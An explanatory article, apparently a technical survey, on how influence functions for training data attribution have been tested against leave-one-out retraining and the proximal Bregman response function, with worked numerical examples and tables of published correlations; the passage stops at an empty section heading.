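# How influence functions have been evaluated, and what the evaluations show

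## What influence functions estimate and how such a claim can be tested

Training data attribution methods trace a machine learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. They score every training example by how much it contributed to a given output of the model, called the query. The query can be as narrow as the probability that a language model gives to "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is", or it can summarise a whole behaviour. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, averaged the log-probability of suitable responses over 300 questions that a model ought to decline to answer.

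Influence functions, the best known of these methods, estimate how the query would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small linear models, in one case with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The direct way to learn what an example contributed is to delete it, train again and compare, which takes a full training run per example. Influence functions are attractive because they avoid this retraining and use only the finished model and its training data.

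### The formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. With $n$ examples, training minimises

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta),$$

and $\hat\theta$ is the point where $R$ is smallest. Koh and Liang's derivation goes as follows.

1. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z$. The best parameters move to a new point $\theta_\epsilon$, which minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$.
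2. At a minimum the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) is zero, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$.
3. Differentiate that equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. This gives $H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
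4. Let the query be a function $f(\theta)$. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting an example reduces its weight from $1/n$ to zero, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ and the predicted change in the query is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$. The estimate is a linear approximation around the current model, so, as Grosse and colleagues note, the predicted change from adding a second copy of the example has the same size and the opposite sign. The formula's sign convention varies between papers. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) omit the minus sign in *TRAK*, for example, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the convention first.

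The training gradient describes how the example changes the parameters, and the query gradient describes which parameter changes affect the query. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian between them as the resistance of the other training data, so an example moves the model further in directions that barely change the loss on those data. When they left out the Hessian in a test on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

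The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, that the change in a training example's weight is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear, and that the loss has second derivatives. Deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions, so practitioners add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, called damping, to make a stable inverse possible.

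### Four numbers by hand

Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the model be a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for a data point $x$ is $\theta-x$, which is −6 for the 10, and the Hessian is 1. With $\theta$ itself as the query, the influence of the 10 is 6. Deleting the 10 should therefore change $\theta$ by −6/4 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, but retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, 2.

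| Deleted number | True new mean | True change | Estimated new mean | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | +1.00 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | 4.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 2.50 | −1.50 |

Every estimate is three quarters of the true change. The true change is $(4-x)/3$, because three numbers remain, while the formula gives $(4-x)/4$, because its Hessian still includes the deleted point. The estimates rank the points correctly but are 25% too small. A test based on rank correlation, such as the linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues, would give them a perfect score, but a test of the predicted sizes would detect the error. With a million data points, the estimates would be too small by one part in a million.

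The error is not always a constant factor, as it is in this example. For logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, Park and colleagues give a more exact formula that divides each score by a term specific to its training example. Without this correction, the scores can be in the wrong order as well as the wrong size.

The choice of query matters too. Suppose the query is the loss on a new observation, 3. At $\theta=4$ that loss is 0.5. The influence estimate for deleting the 10 is again −1.5, which would make the loss −1, but half a square cannot be negative. Deleting the 10 actually moves $\theta$ from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3, so the loss stays at 0.5. The example with the largest score has no effect on this query, and the estimate misses this because deleting one of four points is not a small change.

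These data cannot show whether using the Hessian improves the ranking, because the Hessian here is a single positive number and a method that ignored it would rank the four points identically.

### The methods that recur

A language model's Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that is $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store or invert. The gradient-based methods differ largely in what they use in place of the Hessian.

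EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, treats the layers of the network as independent. It builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each direction. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian. Its Grad-Dot version is the dot product of the training and query gradients. Grad-Cos, also known as Grad-Sim, divides this by the lengths of the two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes how outlier examples with very large gradients get inflated scores, and the division helps with this problem.

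TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up gradient dot products over copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), weighting each by the step size. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes TracIn, which holds the training set fixed and follows the model through training, from influence functions, which start from a change in the training set. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, shrinks the gradients by random projection, corrects them with a curvature matrix computed from the shrunken gradients, and usually averages over several trained models.

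Two common baselines use no gradients. Representation similarity scores a training example by how close the model's internal activations on that example are to its activations on the query. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, does not use the model and ranks documents by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words.

Many evaluations study fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, purpose-made dataset after it has been trained on a large general corpus. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute this takes by freezing the original weights and training only pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to the frozen weights. Gradients then cover far fewer parameters, and repeated training becomes practical. For instance, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter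 model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that influence functions work may mean any of three things.

The counterfactual claim is that the score predicts what the query's value would be if the model were trained on different data. Park and colleagues treat this as the test for any attribution method, and it is the claim that the derivation supports if its assumptions hold.

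The relevance claim is that high-scoring examples bear on the query in a way a person would recognise, for example because the document states the fact or the sentence contains the grammatical construction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by splitting a corpus into a part with a given property and a part without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the part without the property, to confirm that the property came from the examples they had removed. They then checked whether those examples scored highly. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property.

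The utility claim is that the scores are more useful than a method that needs less compute for a task such as cleaning a dataset or choosing text for pretraining. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions when compute is matched.

A training example can be relevant to a model's answer without having much influence on it. If five hundred web pages say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each is relevant, but deleting any one of them probably changes almost nothing. The reverse also happens. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. Their gradient-based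 method, TrackStar, was the best at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Some influential examples did not contain the fact and only reinforced the model's general predictions about common names or types of relation.

Luo and colleagues found that influence scores poorly predicted the effect of deleting or reweighting examples but were still a good guide to which examples to rewrite. In four open-weight models, deleting influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the model declined to answer, although the formula describes this kind of change. Rewriting the responses in those same examples changed this rate much more than rewriting the responses in randomly chosen examples did.

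### What an evaluation has to show

General verdicts on influence functions often rest on evidence for only one of these claims, in one kind of setting. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported poor performance in most of the settings they tried and concluded that the field needs other approaches. They named three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition itself, since a change in parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. Only the problem with the definition would apply to every influence function. The other two are limited to particular approximations and training regimes.

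An evaluation supports a general conclusion, favourable or unfavourable, only if four conditions hold:

1. It measures the quantity that the conclusion is about.
2. The tested setting resembles the one in which people mean to use the method.
3. The comparison includes the best cheap alternative.
4. The difference it reports exceeds the noise.

Because every test uses the same scores, it is easy to miss that the tests measure different things. BM25's lead at finding passages that state a fact is evidence about relevance, but it neither supports nor undermines the counterfactual claim about what deleting training examples would do. Similarly, a method may be good at flagging mislabelled examples but misjudge the effect of deleting them. Park and colleagues warn that results on such auxiliary tasks may depend too heavily on the details of the task.

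The choice of test set can change which method performs better. BM25 beats influence functions in some published fact-tracing tests and loses to them in others. Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to test sets that differ in several ways at once, so they varied one factor at a time. When they raised the number of documents stating each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of the correct documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. A test with one document per fact would have made TRAK look excellent, even though real corpora often state the same fact in many documents.

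Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark covering data selection, toxic-example filtering and fact tracing, list the neglect of simple baselines among the field's problems. In some of their applications, methods that do no attribution matched or beat the attribution methods. Outperforming random selection is therefore weak evidence for an attribution method if a keyword search would have done as well. They also warn that auxiliary steps, such as sampling the chosen examples for diversity, can obscure what the attribution scores contributed. The alternatives available for comparison also depend on access. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish people who can rerun the training, those who have the saved checkpoints, and those who have only the final model. Someone with only the final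 model can compute Grad-Dot but not the full TracIn.

Two training runs on identical data end in different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random. Wei and colleagues treat this variation as noise and average over it, which can take many runs. Suppose that deleting an example raises the loss on the query by 0.001, and that the loss varies between runs on unchanged data with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between a single run with the example and a single run without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, fourteen times the effect, so even a perfect influence function would appear to fail the test. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

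## Testing against retraining without one example

Leave-one-out retraining became the first gold standard for evaluating influence functions because it measures the quantity they estimate. It involves deleting one training example and retraining the model, a slow process that influence functions avoid. In a typical test, researchers choose one test example and compute a score for every training example, predicting how its deletion would change the model's loss on the test example. They then retrain the model without each of dozens or hundreds of training examples in turn, and compare the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones.

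Papers usually report a correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order. Each is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when there is no relation, and neither falls if every estimate is too small by the same factor.

Retraining can mean starting again from random parameters, or continuing from the finished model with the example removed. Continuing takes far less computation, so many of the tests below use it. Some of the disagreement between the tests probably comes from which method they use.

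### The tests of 2017

Koh and Liang first tested a model that meets the formula's assumptions. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its loss is convex, which here means it has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. They picked one test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it in either direction. They then retrained the model without each of those images in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, although they give no correlation coefficient for this test.

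They then deliberately broke the assumptions by training a small convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian needed damping. They deleted each of the 100 most influential images, one at a time, and continued training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps. Pearson's correlation was 0.86.

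The third model was a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, where it has no second derivative. Influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of deleting examples. When Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples rose to 0.95.

Each test covered only the examples with the largest predicted influence. The tests can therefore reveal high-scoring examples whose removal changes little, but not low-scoring examples whose removal has a large effect, because nobody retrained without those. The first test covered 500 images, less than 1% of the training set, so it also does not show whether the scores rank the rest correctly. This may not matter to someone who wants to read the ten most influential examples, but it matters to someone who wants to assign a value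 to every example in a dataset.

Using a misclassified test image also makes the test easier. In Koh and Liang's formula for two-class logistic regression, every score is multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the test image. That probability is above 0.5 for a misclassified image and 0.001 for an image that the model classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence. Other things being equal, the effects to be measured are at least 500 times larger for the misclassified image. Koh and Liang report that the trend held for other test images, but each of their published plots uses a single misclassified one.

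*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) later checked some lower-scoring examples. It used a similar small network, trained on a tenth of MNIST with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. For the 100 highest-scoring training images, the estimates correlated well with the results of retraining. For 100 images around the 30th percentile of scores, the correlation was substantially lower. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because those images have similar scores and even small errors will change their order.

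### Removing groups of examples

The formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and deleting one image out of 55,000 is much closer to that than deleting a quarter of the data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the approximation as inaccurate as they could. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and MNIST. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature or clustered together, some were random, and some contained examples that all pushed the same test prediction in one direction.

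A group's predicted effect on a test example was the sum of its members' scores. These predictions ranked the groups well, with a Spearman correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 in every plot. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small, except for groups whose removal should reduce the test loss.

As in the four-number example, the estimates are too small because the formula's Hessian still includes the deleted data. Removing a group of similar examples can cause a larger error, because the group may supply most of the curvature in the direction that its removal affects. Koh and colleagues found that recomputing the Hessian without the group brought the predictions close to the actual effects, though a larger error remained on the hospital data. Recomputing the Hessian requires a new matrix inverse for every group, which removes much of the method's speed advantage.

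They also constructed counterexamples to the pattern they had observed, so good ranking depends on these datasets and models and is not guaranteed by the formula. All their models were convex, so the result is little evidence about neural networks.

### Deeper and wider networks

Before 2021, the evidence that influence functions could predict the results of retraining neural networks came from very few cases, the best known being Koh and Liang's 2,616-parameter network. Basu and colleagues varied the network's depth, width and regularisation, as well as the test example.

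Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for this task is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With one hidden layer of five units, Spearman's correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In a separate experiment, widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also considerably lower for networks with eight layers than for shallow ones. They attribute this partly to the curvature of the loss, which increased with depth and makes a linear approximation less accurate.

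They then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and retrained after each removal, continuing from the final parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives Spearman's correlations, with the networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

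| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
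| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The correlations decline clearly with depth on MNIST and more mildly on CIFAR-10. Weight decay does not always help, since the correlations for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were higher without it.

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 deletions. A correlation computed from 40 points has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is near zero. The difference between 0.87 and 0.22 is much too large to come from the choice of which 40 images to delete, but that choice could explain the order of the four deepest networks on MNIST. Correlations also depend on the test image. In the small convolutional network, with weight decay and the most influential training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. One test image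 per network is therefore weak evidence for a precise trend.

Basu and colleagues' largest experiment used a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For two random test images, they retrained without each of the 50 most influential training images, and the correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. As a control, they continued training for the same two passes through the data without deleting anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and on the other it rose by 0.066. The model was therefore still changing, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. An exact estimate might have done no better, so the low correlations do not show that the influence estimates were wrong. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing groups of images instead.

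### Checking the negative result

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attribute the difference from the 2021 result to repeating the experiment, as Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests of the effect of size.

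On larger problems, the two papers agree. Epifano and colleagues tested three networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats. Only the smallest network, on MNIST, gave a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Their work removes the evidence from very small networks that size alone makes influence functions perform worse, but influence functions still performed poorly in the larger networks. It is also unsettled whether curvature explains the decline, because the paper's text reports that curvature increased significantly with size on Iris, while a figure caption reports no difference.

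Epifano and colleagues mainly object to how researchers validate the estimates. In two networks they show, one trained on Iris and one on MNIST, Spearman's correlation between the estimated and true changes is about 0.85. The Iris estimates follow the true changes closely apart from scale, but many of the MNIST estimates are far off. They also tracked the test loss as training continued after a deletion. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take to mean that the model had left its original minimum and that the change treated as true included movement unrelated to the deleted example. Basu and colleagues had found similar results whether they continued training or retrained from scratch, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models and datasets.

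Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the procedure was flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. The same flaw weakens the evidence that they are accurate. Koh and Liang also continued training from the final parameters when they tested their convolutional network, and they reported only one test image. But random drift tends to lower a correlation, so it could explain a correlation of 0.2 much more easily than Koh and Liang's 0.86. That result is still good evidence about a 2,616-parameter network and its most influential examples. The low correlations could come from errors in either the influence estimate or the target it was compared with. Epifano and colleagues' own experiments are also limited because they computed influence only through the last layer of each network.

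### When the seed matters more than the example

Changing the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, can change the loss more than deleting an example does. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this effect by comparing leave-one-out scores across training runs.

They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images, and A from B, using about 800 images of handwritten letters. For each training image, they computed how deleting it affected each of 200 test images. Then they repeated everything from different starting parameters, keeping the data in the same order. If an example's effect depended only on the dataset, the two sets of scores would agree.

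The two sets were barely correlated, with Pearson's correlation averaging 0.043 for digits and 0.008 for letters. The top tenths of training images in the two sets had 19% of their members in common for digits and 12% for letters, where chance would give 10%. Changing only the order of the data gave correlations of 0.112 for digits and 0.004 for letters.

This limits how well any estimate can do. Suppose that each leave-one-out score is a stable effect plus noise that is independent between seeds. The correlation between a perfect estimate of the stable effect and the scores from one seed would then be the square root of the correlation between seeds. For the digits, that is $\sqrt{0.043}\approx 0.21$. A method with a correlation of 0.2 would therefore appear to fail the test even though it had almost reached this limit. An influence function computed on the same model could in principle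 do better by also predicting effects specific to that seed, but those effects would be of little use to someone training a new model.

Averaging raised the ceiling for one of the two datasets. K and Søgaard averaged the leave-one-out scores over 20 models and compared the averages with those from 20 other models. For digits, the correlation was 0.595, against 0.238 for single models in the same experiment, which would put the ceiling at about 0.77. For letters, the correlation was still only 0.007. The section on random subsets describes other ways that later methods correct for training noise.

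Influence functions were just as unstable. For digits, their scores from different starting points had a correlation of 0.023, and averaging over 20 models did not help. Small changes in damping also altered the scores a lot, so training noise may not be the only cause of the instability. Grad-Cos scores had a correlation of 0.955. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, however, since BM25 scores would be identical for every seed.

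These results are compatible with the close match that Koh and Liang found. Their logistic regression has one minimum, so the seed doesn't affect the final model. For their convolutional network, they continued training from the final parameters, which avoided the variation a new starting point causes. K and Søgaard retrained each network from scratch, and each new starting point could lead to a different solution.

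Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested for noise separately in each pair of one training and one test example. They trained ten models from different starting points with each training example and ten without it, and saved five checkpoints from each run. For each pair, they then tested whether the average effect of deleting the training example differed from zero. The p-value from this test is small when the effect is large relative to the noise.

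| Training data | Pairs tested | Average p-value of the leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images in three classes | 135,000 | 0.331 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 250,000 | 0.692 |
| All 60,000 MNIST training images | 1,000 | 0.761 |

Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. If no deletion had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. Two of these averages are above 0.5, so the averages are better read as a rough measure of noise than as exact probabilities.

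The starting parameters were a larger source of noise than the order of the data. When Nguyen and colleagues held the starting parameters fixed on the small MNIST set and varied only the order, the average p-value fell to 0.025. It rose to 0.786 when they replaced the small convolutional network with a vision transformer, a larger type of image model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The convolutional networks had some pairs with a clear, repeatable effect, but the transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend finding such low-noise pairs first and evaluating attribution methods on them.

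Noise explains only part of the disagreement. When Nguyen and colleagues looked only at low-noise pairs, the influence estimates correlated better with the leave-one-out effects than they did over all pairs, but still weakly. The estimates agreed more with the effect of taking one additional training step on an example. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that gradient-based scores correspond to a small local change to the finished model, whereas retraining changes the whole course of training. The next section covers the proximal Bregman response function, a local target against which the estimates can be tested instead.

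### Two copies of the same document

Leave-one-out retraining can be unhelpful even with unlimited compute and no noise. Suppose a model learns a fact from two identical documents, either of which would be enough. Each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because deleting it alone changes nothing, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were deleted.

In a small example of this case, two copies of a document state fact A, and one document states fact B. For each fact, a parameter $\theta$ represents how well the model has learned it, from 0 to 1. Each document adds $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$ to the total loss, and weight decay adds $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, with $\lambda=0.1$. With $k$ documents, the loss is smallest at $\theta=k/(k+\lambda)$, which is 0.952 for A and 0.909 for B. The influence function estimates that deleting one document changes $\theta$ by $-(1-\theta)/(k+\lambda)$.

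| Deleted | True change in $\theta$ | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| The only document for B | −0.909 | −0.083 |
| One of the two copies for A | −0.043 | −0.023 |
| Both copies for A | −0.952 | −0.045 |

Deleting one copy has a small true effect because weight decay slightly opposes fitting the fact, and this effect shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ does. The influence function ranks the single deletions correctly, with the document for B above either copy for A, so it would pass a leave-one-out test that used rank correlation. But it ranks whole sources in the wrong order. Deleting both copies has a slightly larger effect than deleting the document for B, yet the sum of the copies' scores is only about half the score of the document for B.

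The estimate is also far too small. The true effect of deleting both copies is 21 times the estimate, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it would be 201 times. Koh and colleagues prove that, for repeated copies of one training point, the true effect lies approximately between the estimate and a multiple of it that grows as regularisation weakens. Recomputing the Hessian without both copies gives exactly −0.952 in this example, but this requires knowing in advance which documents belong together.

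K and Søgaard make the same point with a drawing of a classifier's decision boundary. Removing either of two neighbouring points hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely, so they say it is misleading to call the points uninfluential. They add that TracIn, computed over every training step, may give more credit to whichever point the model sees first, because that point may reduce the loss more. Gradient similarity gives two nearby points similar scores.

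A leave-one-out effect of zero means that the model does not need a particular document given all the others, but the model may still have learned a fact from it. If a fact appears only in two copies of the same document, each copy can score near zero, and someone who pruned the corpus by deleting every such document would delete both copies and lose the fact. Merging exact duplicates before scoring avoids this case, but two articles that state the same fact in different words pose the same problem and are harder to find. Retraining once for each possible pair of removed documents is impractical, since even 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs.

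## Testing against a different definition of influence

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks mainly because they estimate something other than the result of retraining. They devised a series of training procedures that lead from retraining to the influence estimate, and measured how much of the disagreement arises at each step.

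### Five sources of disagreement

The series starts with retraining from the original random parameters, without the chosen example. Each step then changes one thing:

1. Warm-start gap: training continues from the finished model instead of starting again, so it may reach a different minimum.
2. Proximity gap: a penalty discourages the parameters from moving away from the finished model. Damping has this effect in the influence formula.
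3. Non-convergence gap: a new objective, which the finished model already minimises, replaces the training loss. This removes the drift that further training causes in a model that has not converged.
4. Linearisation error: a straight-line approximation replaces the model's true response to the deletion.
5. Solver error: an iterative approximation called LiSSA replaces the exact inverse of the curvature matrix.

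Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they come from changing the question, and only the last two are errors in the answer. For each model they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every procedure. The table shows the average distance between the outputs of successive procedures. The scale of the outputs differs between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

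| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

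The gaps are much larger than the errors in all three neural networks. The errors matter most in the transformer, the only language model tested, where they make up about 5% of the total.

Correlations between the predicted and actual effects are better evidence that the estimates are accurate than small distances between models. Deleting one image out of thousands barely changes a model when a penalty discourages changes to it, so two procedures can produce almost identical models and still give different values for the deletion's tiny effect.

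### The proximal Bregman response function

The third step produces what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$r(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the finished model's parameters, $f$ is the model's output, $z$ is the example to delete and $\lambda$ is the damping. A positive $\epsilon$ reduces the example's weight in this formula, so deletion corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$.

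The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s),$$

which measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ lies above the tangent drawn at the old output $y^s$. For the usual losses, minimising this term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values. When $\epsilon=0$, the finished model is already the minimum, even if training stopped early.

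The damped influence formula gives the slope of this response at $\epsilon=0$ if the Hessian is replaced with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this result to describe the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the PBRF as an answer to the original formula's poor performance. Using the slope to estimate the effect of fully deleting an example still introduces linearisation error.

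Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with three targets on a tenth of MNIST. The first three columns of numbers are Spearman's correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF | PBRF, Pearson's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
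| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when the true value is zero. The correlations with retraining from scratch are therefore indistinguishable from zero, but most of those with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance. LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 is much lower than its Pearson correlation of 0.93, perhaps because a few deletions with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation. The deleted examples were chosen at random, whereas the fragility tests deleted the most influential ones. Random examples usually have smaller effects, which makes agreement with retraining harder to detect.

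Another experiment shows that much of the improvement does not depend on the PBRF's unusual objective. Bae and colleagues continued ordinary training twice, once with the example and once without it, and added the difference in parameters to the finished model. Compared with continued training alone, this correction raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on the clothing images. The PBRF gave 0.98 and 0.91. Drift from further training therefore explains much of the mismatch, and a control run can correct for it.

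Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC on language models by checking that its estimates correlated with the PBRF. This is evidence that EK-FAC computes local influence well with an amount of compute that is feasible for large models, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted the high-scoring documents and repeated pretraining.

### Was the target changed to suit the method?

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's objective is non-standard and "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". For example, the same damping constant appears in both the influence estimate and the PBRF it is tested against.

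In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose that training stopped early, at $\theta=3.5$ instead of 4. Training to convergence without the 10 would then move $\theta$ to 2, a change of −1.5. This change is the sum of a drift of +0.5, which would happen even with the 10 included, and a deletion effect of −2. The PBRF changes $\theta$ by $-1.625/(0.75+\lambda)$, and the influence function estimates a change of $-1.625/(1+\lambda)$.

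| Damping $\lambda$ | PBRF change | Influence estimate | Estimate as share of PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.17 | −1.63 | 75% |
| 1 | −0.93 | −0.81 | 87.5% |
| 9 | −0.167 | −0.163 | 97.5% |

Heavier damping brings the estimate closer to the PBRF but moves both away from the actual effect of deletion. Bae and colleagues likewise found that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors in their networks but widened the proximity gap. They used light damping, 0.001 in most experiments, so heavy damping does not explain their high correlations. But because of this trade-off, a high correlation with the PBRF is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the damping and the remaining gap to retraining.

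The PBRF is still useful for developing algorithms. If estimates from a new way of inverting the curvature matrix correlate poorly with retraining, the cause could be the algorithm, early stopping, or retraining that reached a different minimum. Comparing the estimates with the PBRF instead rules out the last two causes. The comparison cannot show how training on different data would have changed the model.

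### How soon the predictions fade

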